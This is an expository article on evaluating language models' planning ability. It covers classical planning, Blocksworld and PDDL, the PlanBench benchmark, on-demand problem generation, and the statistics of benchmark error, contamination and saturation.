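# Fixed planning benchmarks and on-demand problem generation in the evaluation of language models

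## Planning problems and how language models are tested on them

Planning, in artificial intelligence, is the task of finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a desired one. Researchers have worked on it since the 1960s and have used it to test large language models since 2022. The usual test is a fixed benchmark, a published list of problems that stays the same across evaluations. Critics prefer to generate new problems for each evaluation, using one program to set the difficulty and another to check the answers. Planning suits this approach unusually well because a computer can both generate formally specified problems and check their solutions.

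### States, actions and goals

That formal version goes by the name of classical planning. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on standards in planning research, define a classical planning problem by six things:

- S, a finite set of states, meaning every situation the world can be in
- s₀, the state at the start
- G, the states within S that count as reaching the goal
- A, the actions, only some of which are possible in any given state
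- f, the transition function: f(a, s) is the one state that results from taking action a in state s
- c, the cost of each action, never below zero

A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action is possible in the state left by the previous one, and the last action leads into G. This definition assumes that the planner knows the starting state exactly, actions never fail, and nothing else changes the state. Other branches of the field drop these assumptions one at a time to deal with chance, unknown starting states or actions that take time.

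The standard toy example is Blocksworld, which has some blocks, a table and a single hand. The hand can pick a block up from the table, put it down on the table, stack it on another block or unstack it from one. It can hold only one block at a time and lift only a clear block, meaning one with nothing on top. Three blocks A, B and C allow 13 arrangements with the hand empty and 9 more with a block in the hand, so S has 22 states.

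Suppose that at the start C sits on A, while A and B stand on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. Six actions do it:

| Step | Action | Result (stacks from bottom to top) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | A–C, B |
| 1 | unstack C from A | A, B; C in the hand |
| 2 | put down C | A, B, C |
| 3 | pick up B | A, C; B in the hand |
| 4 | stack B on C | A, C–B |
| 5 | pick up A | C–B; A in the hand |
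| 6 | stack A on B | C–B–A |

There is no shorter plan, since all three blocks have to move and each move takes a lift and a release.

Two wrong answers are easy to give. One begins by picking up A, which is impossible because C is on top of it. The other achieves only the first half of the goal, by unstacking C, putting it down, picking up A and stacking A on B. Every step is legal, but B ends up stuck under A and still on the table.

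A validator is a program that checks such answers. The usual one is VAL, first built to check several thousand competition entries (Howey, Long and Fox, *VAL*, 2004). It tests whether the plan can be executed and whether the final state satisfies the goal. VAL accepts the six-step plan because every action can be executed and the plan ends with A on B and B on C. The plan that starts with A fails at its first action, which requires A to be clear. The four-step plan runs to the end but fails because B is not on C. VAL also suggests repairs. In a sample from the documentation of a JavaScript wrapper for the tool (Pkg Stats, *ai-planning-val*), the message "Goal not achieved" is followed by "Set p to true", where p is the missing fact in a tiny test problem. For the four-step plan, the equivalent advice would be to make "B on C" true.

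VAL checks a plan without comparing it to a reference answer. Someone who went wrong with the four-step plan could take A off again, put it down, and then build the tower correctly. VAL would accept the resulting ten-action plan, even though it is clumsy.

### Domains, instances and planners

Listing 22 states by hand is feasible. Five blocks already give 866, so planning researchers write problems in a compact language, the Planning Domain Definition Language or PDDL, which dates from 1998. It splits a problem into two files. The domain file holds whatever all problems of a family share, which is mainly the kinds of facts that can be true and the actions. In Blocksworld the action of picking up a block looks like this:

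```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (clear ?x) (on-table ?x) (arm-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (not (clear ?x))
               (not (on-table ?x)) (not (arm-empty))))
```

The precondition lists the facts that must hold beforehand, and the effect lists the facts that become true or stop being true. The second file describes a single instance. For the example above it contains little more than this:

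```
(:objects a b c)
(:init (on c a) (on-table a) (on-table b)
       (clear c) (clear b) (arm-empty))
(:goal (and (on a b) (on b c)))
```

"Domain" means a family of problems, such as Blocksworld or logistics, and "instance" or "problem" means one concrete task within it. Generating a thousand new instances of Blocksworld does not add a new domain. Much of the argument about benchmarks depends on this distinction.

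A classical planner is a search program that reads the two files and looks for a plan. All its information about blocks or trucks comes from those files. The most popular approach searches forward from the start and chooses which state to explore next using a heuristic, an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal that the planner computes from the problem itself. Fast Downward, a widely used planner of this type, is the baseline in many studies of language models.

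Satisficing planning accepts any valid plan, while optimal planning requires a plan with the lowest total cost, which means a shortest plan if all actions cost the same. Optimal planning can be much harder. As Katz and colleagues point out, any Blocksworld instance can be solved without search by putting every block on the table and then building the goal from the bottom up. Finding a shortest plan in the same domain is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently on all large instances. VAL can quickly confirm that a plan is valid, but confirming that no lower-cost plan exists is in general as hard as planning itself. A model that does well at finding any valid plan in Blocksworld may have learned the simple procedure, in which case its success would tell us little about domains where no such procedure exists. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival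 State-of-the-Art Planners*, read the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and found that it often does use this procedure in Blocksworld.

Benchmark titles use the word "planning" more loosely than this formal tradition does. Tests that ask for a travel itinerary or a meeting calendar mostly involve fitting activities into limited time and money. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, would call that scheduling, which they rank as easier than planning in theory. Such tests still belong to the subject because their makers present them as tests of planning. But many have no PDDL files, so someone has to write a checker for each kind of task.

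### PlanBench

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known fixed benchmark in the formal tradition. It originally had two domains, Blocksworld and Logistics. In Logistics, trucks carry packages within cities and airplanes carry them between cities. The benchmark has 600 Blocksworld instances in the main set, another 500 for one special question type, and 285 Logistics instances. It also includes obfuscated versions, which replace the meaningful names with misleading words or random strings but keep the structure the same. Across all question types, there are about 26,250 prompts. A third domain, Depots, came later.

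The main Blocksworld instances are small. They have three to five blocks, and their shortest plans run from 2 to 16 steps.

To create a test item, a generator draws a random start and goal in PDDL, and a planner solves the instance to supply a reference plan. Templates then turn each fact and action into an English phrase. The prompt gives the rules of the domain, one solved example and the new instance. After the model answers, a parser converts each line of the answer into a PDDL action and passes the result to the validator. If the parser cannot extract a plan, the answer counts as wrong. The score is the share of instances for which the model produces a valid plan.

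This scoring does not penalize plans for being longer than necessary, as one of the paper's examples shows. The red block is on the blue one, the yellow block is on the orange one, and the goal is to have orange on red. The reference plan takes four steps to move yellow to the table and then put orange on red, leaving red on blue. GPT-4 unstacked all the blocks before building, so it also moved red to the table. Its plan took six steps and got full credit. The same answer would have failed under PlanBench's separate question type for optimal plans.

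There are eight question types in all, and only these two ask for a plan from scratch. In the others the model has to:

- judge whether a given plan works, and name what goes wrong if it does not
- predict the state after a series of actions
- cope with a goal stated in a different way
- reuse part of an earlier plan
- replan after an unexpected change
- carry a pattern over from an example plan to a new instance

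Valmeekam and colleagues designed PlanBench as a toolkit that includes a problem generator, which they released with the rest. The README, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms under *PlanBench*, describes a script with settings for the number of instances and the maximum number of blocks, which is five by default. The script builds on generators from the planning competitions and adds filters. Anyone can use it to generate a new or larger test set with a single command.

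In practice, researchers, including PlanBench's own makers, have mostly used the released list of problems. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, write that since 2022 they had "continually retested new models on one particular subset", the 600 small Blocksworld problems, although they had intended the suite to be extensible. The project's GitHub page, *LLMs and Planning*, has a leaderboard for what it calls the static test set. Among other groups' papers, *Deliberate Planning in Language Models with Symbolic Representation* (2025) treats PlanBench as a dataset of 600 instances and concentrates on plan generation, and *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) runs its tests on four of the released datasets. *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) lists "static, predefined datasets" among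 PlanBench's limitations, which is a fair description of how people use the benchmark, although the software is not limited to those datasets.

Some papers, however, have used new problems. For their 2024 paper, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati added 110 harder problems with 6 to 20 blocks. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) used the PlanBench framework to generate 9,132 new tasks with 3 to 12 blocks. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) built 112 new cases for the replanning question and discarded any that matched one of 2,207 published PlanBench problems, even if the objects had different names. Both 2026 papers are about training models, which requires many problems and a test set kept separate from the training problems.

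These papers are too few to estimate how common reuse is, but the motive for it is clear. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) gives comparison with earlier results as the reason for choosing widely used datasets, including the 600 problems. A score on a private set of new instances is hard to compare with anyone else's. A fixed list avoids this problem, and any replacement needs another way to make scores comparable, such as published generator settings and random seeds.

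### The complaints and the proposed remedy

Critics make three complaints about fixed benchmarks. The first concerns domain coverage, the number of different kinds of planning that a benchmark includes. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PlanningBench*, object that many benchmarks draw on a small number of domains and so test a narrow range of planning structures. (Planning researchers also use "coverage" for the number of tasks a planner solves, which is something else.)

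Fixed benchmarks also risk contamination, where their problems and solutions enter the training data of later models once the benchmark is public. A model may then recall an answer instead of working it out. Katz and colleagues note that solutions to the familiar competition problems are available online.

The last complaint is saturation. When the leading models all score near the maximum, the benchmark can no longer be used to rank them. GPT-4 solved 34.3 percent of the 600 Blocksworld problems in 2023, and OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8 percent a year later.

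The proposed remedy is to generate problems on demand. For each evaluation, a generator produces new instances at a chosen difficulty, and a program checks the answers. Generators and checkers for formal domains have existed for years. Katz and colleagues count ready-made generators for more than 60 PDDL domains, and the Blocksworld generator in the *pddl generators* collection lets the user set the number of blocks, up to 200 as supplied. Corrêa and colleagues used this approach to create 45 new tasks in each of eight domains, with Blocksworld instances of up to 477 blocks. Zhao and colleagues extend it to more than 30 types of everyday task, such as staff rosters and travel. In their version, a language model writes both the problem and a checklist for marking it, which is less rigorous than checking plans against a PDDL file with VAL.

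Generating problems on demand answers some of the three complaints better than others. Larger instances can lower scores that have reached the ceiling, at least for a time. Fresh instances keep models from copying known answers, provided they really are new. Katz and colleagues warn that a generator can produce the same problem twice under different names, and small instances make this likely. With three blocks, there are 156 ways to pair a complete starting arrangement with a different complete goal, but only 26 if one ignores which block has which letter. Generation does not extend domain coverage by itself, because a Blocksworld generator produces only Blocksworld problems. Somebody has to write each further domain or get a language model to do it.

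How much any of this matters depends partly on statistics, specifically on how much a score on a few hundred problems from two domains can show about planning elsewhere. Surveys of existing benchmarks show how narrow, saturated and error-prone they are. The most direct evidence on contamination comes from controlled comparisons that test the same models on familiar, fresh and renamed problems. Studies of generators test whether the difficulty settings have the effects their names suggest, and comparisons with hand-written tasks show what generated problems leave out.

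## What a fixed set of problems can measure: the statistical argument

A score on a fixed benchmark is an average over the problems in it. That is enough for some purposes, such as the driving test with published questions that Wang (2025) describes in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Learners have to know exactly those questions, so the choice of questions adds no error. But hardly anyone needs PlanBench's particular 600 Blocksworld problems solved. They stand in for a much larger population, and another 600 would have produced a somewhat different score. *New Report* (2026), from NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" on the listed problems from "generalized accuracy" across the wider population. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

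### The margin of error on 467 problems

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the problems in a test as random draws from an unseen, infinite population. Suppose a model solves a share p of that population. Each result is then 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and its variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Averaging n independent results divides the variance by n, so the standard error of the score is

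SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

About 95 percent of the time, the score lands within 1.96 standard errors of the true value.

The PlanningBench evaluation by Zhao and colleagues has 467 problems. GPT-5.4 solved 63.17 percent of them at its highest reasoning setting and 58.56 percent at the next-highest. The standard errors are 2.23 and 2.28 points, which give 95 percent margins of error of about 4.4 and 4.5 points. If one treats the two runs as independent, the gap of 4.61 points has a standard error of √(2.23² + 2.28²) = 3.19 points. The gap is therefore about 1.4 standard errors, and its 95 percent interval, about −1.6 to +10.9 points, includes zero.

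The factor of 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, object that many tests are too small for this to hold. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true score 95 percent of the time did so 92.5 percent of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula designed for proportions. The choice hardly matters for the 467 problems, where the Wilson interval for the higher score differs from the simple one by about a tenth of a point at each end. It matters a lot for small sets with scores near 100 percent. If a model solved all 45 tasks in a domain, the simple formula would give a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval would run from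 92 to 100 percent.

### What a paired comparison adds

Both GPT-5.4 settings faced the same 467 problems, and the calculation above ignores that. A paired comparison gives each problem a value of +1 if only the higher setting solved it, −1 if only the lower one did, and 0 if both succeeded or both failed. The average is still 4.61 points, but problems that are easy or hard for both settings now contribute zeros instead of noise. If the two runs disagree on a share q of the problems, the standard error of the gap becomes

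√((q − 0.0461²) / 467)

Two unrelated runs with these scores would disagree on about 48 percent of the problems, which again gives the 3.19 points. At 26 percent disagreement the gap just reaches the usual threshold for significance, and at 10 percent it is more than three standard errors. The two overall scores do not determine q, so testing whether the gap is real requires the results for each problem.

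Without them, one can use a rule of thumb from Wang, who compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models on a range of tests and found that the paired standard error of a gap is usually about as large as the standard error of a single score. Here that is roughly 2.3 points, so the gap is about 2.0 standard errors, right at the threshold.

Some of the remaining noise comes from the models, which can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Averaging each model's results over repeated attempts reduces this noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that an unpaired comparison needs a gap of 11 points to reach significance, and a paired comparison needs 8. A paired comparison that also averages over repeated attempts needs 2 to 4.

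Miller also provides a formula for choosing the size of a test in advance. To detect a true gap δ 80 percent of the time, at the usual 5 percent false-positive rate, one needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

where V is the variance of the per-problem difference. For a gap of 3 points, Miller's worked example arrives at 969 problems. It uses V = 1/9, but the assumptions behind it (success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, a correlation of 0.5 between the models, no randomness in the answers) actually give V = 1/12, and hence about 727 problems. With a single pass-or-fail answer per problem, V rises to 5/12, and a 467-problem test can then reliably detect only gaps of about 8.4 points or more. Ten answers per problem would bring this down to 4.4 points, just under the gap between the two GPT-5.4 settings.

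### Few problems or few domains

So far we have treated every problem as an independent draw. But planning problems are grouped into domains, and a model that does well on one Blocksworld problem will probably do well on the next. This correlation adds a second source of error.

Suppose a benchmark has D domains with n problems each. A model has a true success rate in each domain, and these rates vary between domains with a standard deviation of s_d. Within a domain, individual results scatter around the domain's rate with a standard deviation of s_i. The model's average in one domain then has a variance of s_d² + s_i²/n. More problems shrink the second term, but the domain itself remains a single draw. Averaging over D domains divides everything by D:

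Var = s_d²/D + s_i²/(Dn)

Take s_d = 0.2 and s_i = 0.5, which is the most that pass-or-fail results can vary.

| Domains | Problems per domain | Total problems | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 | 600 | 0.143 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 0.142 |
| 30 | 20 | 600 | 0.042 |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.200 |

With two domains, using ten times as many problems barely reduces the error, while spreading the original 600 over 30 domains cuts it by more than two thirds. The binomial formula gives 600 problems a standard error of at most 0.02, and so a margin of error of 4 points, but the two-domain test's actual margin is 28 points. The last row is the relevant one for on-demand generation. If a Blocksworld generator could produce unlimited problems, researchers could measure a model's success rate in Blocksworld exactly, but their estimate of its success rate in planning generally would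 still have a standard error of 20 points.

The value of 0.2 for s_d is an assumption, and the result depends on it. At this value, about 14 percent of the total variance lies between domains. Statisticians call this share the intraclass correlation, ρ, and researchers have measured it for other kinds of tests made up of groups of related problems.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template yields many variants with different names and numbers. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, one small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws. With 10 variants from each of 10 templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. About three quarters of the variance lay between templates, and going from 5 to 10 variants per template reduced the spread by only about 2 percent. *DiagnosticIQ*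 (2026), a test of maintenance advice for industrial equipment, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule and a ρ near 0.9. Its questions carry about as much information as 130 independent ones, which widens the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 points, too wide to separate the three leading models.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from 12 software projects, is a counterexample. Qiu found that the project a task comes from explains only about 3 percent of the variance in a typical system's results. Drawing 40 tasks from two projects instead of from the whole set raised the standard deviation modestly, from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

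Two Blocksworld problems resemble each other less than two variants of a template do, and probably more than two bugs in the same software project, so the correlation for planning problems may well fall between those two cases. But even the low figure, ρ = 0.034, makes a test with two large domains much less precise. The variance grows by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ, known as the design effect. With n = 300 problems per domain, this factor is about 11, which raises the standard error from 0.02 to nearly 0.07.

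Pairing does not remove this error, because one model's lead over another can also vary by domain. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined neighbouring pairs among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, an exam-style test with 14 subjects. The median design effect was only 1.88, but one pair had a design effect of 31.5 because most of the gap came from particular subjects. For that pair, a margin of error that ignored the subjects would have been more than five times too narrow.

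A benchmark with very few domains also provides almost no data for estimating s_d. The usual remedy is to resample whole groups and measure how much the score changes. When Qiu tried this on tasks from two software projects, the 95 percent intervals contained the true score only 53 percent of the time, and with one project they never contained it. A reliable margin of error for a two-domain planning test therefore needs an estimate of s_d from a broader test.

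Qiu notes that the simple formula overstates the error when a test includes a large share of the groups that exist, and that ignoring this made the predictions wrong by 13 to 35 percent. Someone who cares about only 12 software projects and tests 8 of them, for example, has to estimate results for only the other 4. Planning has no closed list of domains, so the correction does little to reduce the error there.

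The formula also assumes that the domains are a random sample, but researchers picked Blocksworld and Logistics because both were familiar and came with generators. If such domains are easier than most, the results are biased in a way the standard error does not measure.

Other choices that look harmless can have the same effect. In *Can We Count on LLMs?*, Ball, Chen and Herley (2024) asked GPT-4 to count a word in freshly generated lists, with 500 new lists for each version of the task. On lists of 20 items, it was right 48.2 percent of the time. Rewording the question raised this to 76.2 percent, and replacing "mango" and "peach" with "airedale" and "aspidistra" lowered it to 29.6 percent. Both changes were much larger than the binomial margin of about 4.4 points. Ball and colleagues use the term "fixed-effect fallacy" for treating the wording as a constant when it is one draw from many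 possible wordings. Current models may be steadier than GPT-4, but for any model the binomial margin is a lower limit on the error, even when every instance is new.

### Why a saturated benchmark stops separating models

A nearly perfect score is a poor measure of a model's capability, even though its small binomial standard error makes it look very precise. The standard error shrinks as scores approach 100 percent, but the differences between models' scores shrink even faster.

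Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, makes this exact. In its one-parameter form, the Rasch model, each test-taker has an ability θ and each problem a difficulty b, and the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

When ability equals difficulty, p is 50 percent. The information in a problem measures how precisely a result on it pins down θ. It equals the square of the slope of this curve divided by the variance of the result. The slope happens to be p(1 − p), and so is the variance, which leaves

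I = p(1 − p)

The information from one problem is 0.25 at a 50 percent success rate, 0.09 at 90 percent and about 0.01 at 99 percent. Information adds up across problems, so about 25 problems at 99 percent provide as much as one at 50 percent.

Suppose two models score 98 and 99 percent on 600 equally difficult problems. If the runs are treated as independent, the scores are 1.4 standard errors apart, which is not significant. Under the Rasch model, these scores imply an ability difference of 0.70 logits. If the same models were given 600 harder problems, chosen so that the weaker one solves half, the stronger one would solve 67 percent, and the gap would be about 6 standard errors.

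Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) applied this in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. Their model adds a discrimination parameter a for each problem, which describes how sharply success rises with ability, and the information becomes a²p(1 − p). They estimated both parameters for each problem from the results of 102 language models on six existing benchmarks. They then tested successive training snapshots of six other models, each time choosing the problem with the most information at the current estimate of ability. Since a model should improve during training, a useful score should rise with each snapshot. With only ten problems per benchmark, the rank correlation between training progress and score was 0.48 for the comparison method and 0.76 for the adaptive one.

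This supports the theory, but applying it to individual problems requires caution. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) also found that many benchmark problems appear to carry almost no information, especially about the weakest and strongest models. This comes partly from treating the estimated difficulties as exact. Averaging over the uncertainty in those estimates largely avoided the loss of information, and tended to reverse the ranking of the problems for some levels of ability. Wang adds that a handful of problems, however well chosen, cannot give a reliable signal when models answer inconsistently. A single number may also not be enough to describe a model's ability. Hofmann and colleagues got their best results with a separate scale for each of six benchmarks, rather than a single scale for all of them.

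Adaptive testing can only choose from existing problems. If the strongest model solves nearly all of them, no selection will help much, and someone has to supply harder ones. A generator can do that in bulk, provided its settings control difficulty.

### Recalled answers

Contamination distorts a score in a different way, by shifting it instead of widening its margin. A simple model is enough to see how. Let m be the share of problems whose answers the language model recalls from training, and a its success rate when it has to work the answer out. If the recalled problems are no easier or harder than the rest, then

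score = m + (1 − m)a

Suppose a model recalls the answers to half the problems and can solve 40 percent of problems without recall. It scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 70 percent. A second model that recalls no answers and solves 65 percent ranks below it, but would score 25 points higher on fresh problems. Adding more problems from the same leaked source would only make the estimate of the inflated 70 percent more precise.

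The inflation is m(1 − a), here 30 points. It shrinks as a rises, because a strong model would have solved most of the recalled problems anyway. For the same reason, a high score on an old benchmark is poor evidence of contamination. A model could score 98 percent by recalling the answers to all the problems it cannot solve, or without recalling any answers.

Evaluators cannot separate m from a with one score, but they can if they also test the model on fresh problems of equal difficulty. If the model above scores 70 percent on the published set and 40 percent on the fresh one, then m = (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.5. Small amounts of recall are harder to detect. With 600 problems in each set, the difference between the two scores has a margin of error of more than 5 points, and a model that recalled 5 percent of the answers would gain only 3 points. If the fresh problems are slightly harder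 than the published ones, the comparison will suggest contamination where there is none.

### A recipe for every Blocksworld problem

Fresh instances reduce m to zero, as long as they really are new. But they don't show how the model reaches its answers. In Blocksworld, it may simply follow the two-stage recipe described earlier, putting every block on the table and then building the goal stacks from the bottom up.

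The first stage cannot get stuck, because every stack has a clear block on top. It leaves every block on the table with nothing on it. In the second stage, each block goes onto one already in its final place, so it never has to move again. The recipe takes careful bookkeeping but no search. The six-step plan for three blocks in the earlier example follows it. With N blocks, the recipe needs at most 4(N − 1) actions, because each block except the bottom one of a tower may have to come down and go back up, at two actions each way. For the 477-block problems that Corrêa and colleagues generated, that is at most 1,904 actions.

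Planning researchers call such a recipe a generalized policy. A model that has learned it will solve new Blocksworld problems, even with more blocks, until it loses track of the state. The model really can solve Blocksworld, so this is not memorisation in the sense of the last formula. But the skill may not carry over to a domain with dead ends, where an early mistake makes the goal unreachable and there is no equivalent of putting everything on the table. The recipe raises the success rate in one domain to nearly 1 and leaves the others unchanged, which increases s_d in the variance formula. Evaluators can detect this by testing the model on new domains, but not by drawing new instances from the same generator.

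A standard planning problem can be this easy even though planning has a reputation as one of the hardest tasks in computer science. Katz and colleagues note that planning is PSPACE-hard in general for problems written in a compact language. For the basic form, in which every fact is simply true or false, deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, though the time needed may be enormous. "Complete" means that the problem belongs to this class and is as hard as anything in it.

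A small planning problem can take a long time to solve because the plan itself is long. For example, 20 facts, all false at the start, can represent the digits of a binary number. Twenty actions, one per digit, can be defined so that the only possible move in any state is to raise the number by one. If the goal is to make all the facts true, the shortest plan has 1,048,575 actions, although the problem's description fits on a page. Executing the plan takes very little memory because it requires tracking only the current state.

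A general planner has to handle any domain someone might write, and PSPACE-completeness describes the hardest of them. Blocksworld has one fixed set of rules, which happen to allow a shortcut. The two results do not conflict, because the PSPACE-completeness of planning in general does not determine how hard a particular domain is.

A domain's complexity class also doesn't describe its typical instances. Worst-case results concern how effort grows as problems get larger, and a hard domain can still produce mostly easy problems. Finding shortest plans in Blocksworld is NP-complete, yet with five blocks there are only 866 states, and a computer can check them all in an instant. Difficulty also depends on the solver. In Gripper, a competition domain in which a robot carries balls from one room to another, a person sees at once what to do. Katz and colleagues explain that it nevertheless challenges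 planners that rely purely on forward search, because the balls are interchangeable and the search explores many equivalent states. A complexity class or a block count is therefore a poor substitute for running solvers on the instances.

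## Surveys of existing benchmarks: coverage, saturation and faulty items

A narrow benchmark does less harm if researchers can combine it with others that cover different tasks, but in everyday planning they mostly can't. Zhao and colleagues compared their PlanningBench with eleven earlier benchmarks and counted nine that contain a single task type. Seven of those nine have "travel" or "trip" in their names.

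| Benchmark | Task types | From real scenarios | No tools needed | Adjustable difficulty | Tested as training data | Definite best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 1 | yes | no | no | no | no |
| TravelBench | 1 | yes | no | no | no | no |
| TRIP-Bench | 1 | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| WorldTravel | 1 | yes | no | no | no | no |
| DeepPlanning | 2 | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
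| CostBench | 1 | no | no | yes | no | no |
| COMPASS | 1 | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| ReliabilityBench | 4 | no | no | yes | no | no |
| TripTailor | 1 | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| ChinaTravel | 1 | yes | no | no | no | no |
| TripCraft | 1 | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| PlanningBench | 30+ | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Zhao and colleagues are promoting their own benchmark, PlanningBench, against the others in the table. They chose the columns, and only PlanningBench has a "yes" in all of them. They also chose the rows, leaving out ACPBench and PlanBench, though their text cites PlanBench. *ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) covers 13 PDDL domains, which would have made it by far the broadest competitor. A program derives its questions about actions and plans from PDDL files, so its makers can add more without extra human work.

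Critics are right that PlanBench is narrow. Kokel and colleagues describe it as mainly a Blocksworld test. They also had a benchmark to promote, but about four in five of PlanBench's original instances are Blocksworld problems.

Counting domains can also exaggerate breadth. Eleven of ACPBench's 13 domains also appear in AutoPlanBench, a set of 12 domains with descriptions written by a language model, so the two together cover 14 domains rather than 25. Several of the 14 are similar, since Logistics, Ferry and Grippers all involve carrying things from place to place. PlanningBench's count of "30+" may also overstate its breadth, because rosters, timetables and room bookings may all be problems of assigning people or things to slots.

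Formal planning has plenty of unused material. *Text2World* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,801 PDDL files from public repositories and planning competitions. Removing near-duplicates and poor files left 264 domains, and the team wrote and checked English descriptions for 103 of them. The benchmark asks models to write a domain's rules rather than plan in it, but someone could build a planning test from the same collection. For now, one narrow benchmark often represents the whole field. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists only PlanBench under "Planning".

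### How many benchmarks have saturated

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied saturation in 60 text benchmarks. They began with the 190 benchmarks that large AI developers had used in 61 reports between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports and had usable leaderboards, then added others to fill gaps in areas such as multilingual testing. The final set includes MMLU and HumanEval but no dedicated planning benchmark, so the findings apply to planning only by analogy.

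Their definition has two conditions. The top models must be statistically indistinguishable, and their scores must be close to the highest that anyone can expect on the test. If only the first condition holds, they speak of stagnation. To measure this, they take the highest score s₁, the fifth-highest score s₅ and the number of problems n:

SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n )

S = exp( −((s₁ − s₅) / SE)² )

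S ranges from 0 to 1, and values of 0.7 or more count as high saturation. For example, if the five best models on a 600-problem test score between 95 and 98 percent, the standard error is 5.2 points and S is 0.72, just above the threshold.

The inner square root, √n, is a strange choice because it treats 600 problems as if there were about 24. Akhtar and colleagues justify it as a way to stop huge benchmarks from dominating the results. With the full 600, the standard error would be 1.1 points and S would fall to 0.0003, in the lowest category. When they used the full number of problems on their data, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18 percent of benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five. Comparisons between benchmarks therefore depend less on this choice than any count of saturated benchmarks does.

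The index also leaves out the second condition, because it uses the best observed score in place of the ceiling. Five models scoring between 30 and 33 percent on the same 600 problems would get an S of 0.95, even though this is stagnation that a better model could end.

With those reservations, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high saturation, and 14 of these were above 0.9. Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks, affecting 55 percent of those older than five years and 43 percent of those less than two years old. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age and test size were the most consistent predictors in a regression that included the other factors. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of the formula. The same scores of 95 to 98 percent on 6,000 problems would give an S of 0.35 instead of 0.72.

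Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private test sets, and they reject the hypothesis that public ones saturate faster. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to support that conclusion. If two of the four had saturated, the 95 percent interval for the saturation rate of private benchmarks would run from 15 to 85 percent, so secrecy could help a great deal or not at all.

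A better reason to doubt that secrecy prevents saturation is that models can get better at the task without seeing the test problems. Keeping problems private only stops models from recalling the answers. A hidden set of five-block problems will saturate once models can reliably solve five-block problems. A generator that produces unlimited new problems at a fixed difficulty is in effect a private test set, so it will saturate in the same way.

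Benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and some, such as BIG-Bench Hard, had stayed useful despite years of exposure. However, the comparison is weak because the groups differed so much in age. Crowdsourced benchmarks were the oldest, and fully synthetic ones had low saturation but were recent. Benchmarks built from templates, as PlanBench is, were about as saturated as others. These results do not strongly favour hand-written problems over generated ones, but they also do not support the idea that generation alone keeps a benchmark useful.

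### PlanBench scores since 2022

Valmeekam and colleagues called progress on PlanBench from GPT-3 to mid-2024 "surprisingly slow". OpenAI's o1-preview then nearly solved the main Blocksworld set, though they judged it far from saturating the full suite. The table gives some scores since GPT-4, as percentages, for models that wrote the plans themselves. "Renamed" marks the obfuscated versions.

| Model | Blocksworld | Renamed Blocksworld | Logistics | Renamed Logistics | Depots |
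|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.3 | | | | |
| GPT-4o | 24.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | | |
| o1-preview | 97.8 | | | | |
| GPT-5.4 | | 33.3 | 49.3 | 7.3 | 21.3 |
| Gemini-3-flash | | 97.0 | 96.8 | 97.5 | 99.2 |

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) report the GPT-4o figures in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, where they used the model as a baseline. The last two rows are from *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, which tested each model three times on 50 problems per set. Without an outside planner, Gemini-3-flash averaged about 97 percent across the four sets.

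The rows do not form a clean time series. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 in Blocksworld, but the two were tested on different samples with different prompts. More surprisingly, GPT-5.4 averaged 28 percent, while the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 77 percent in the same study.

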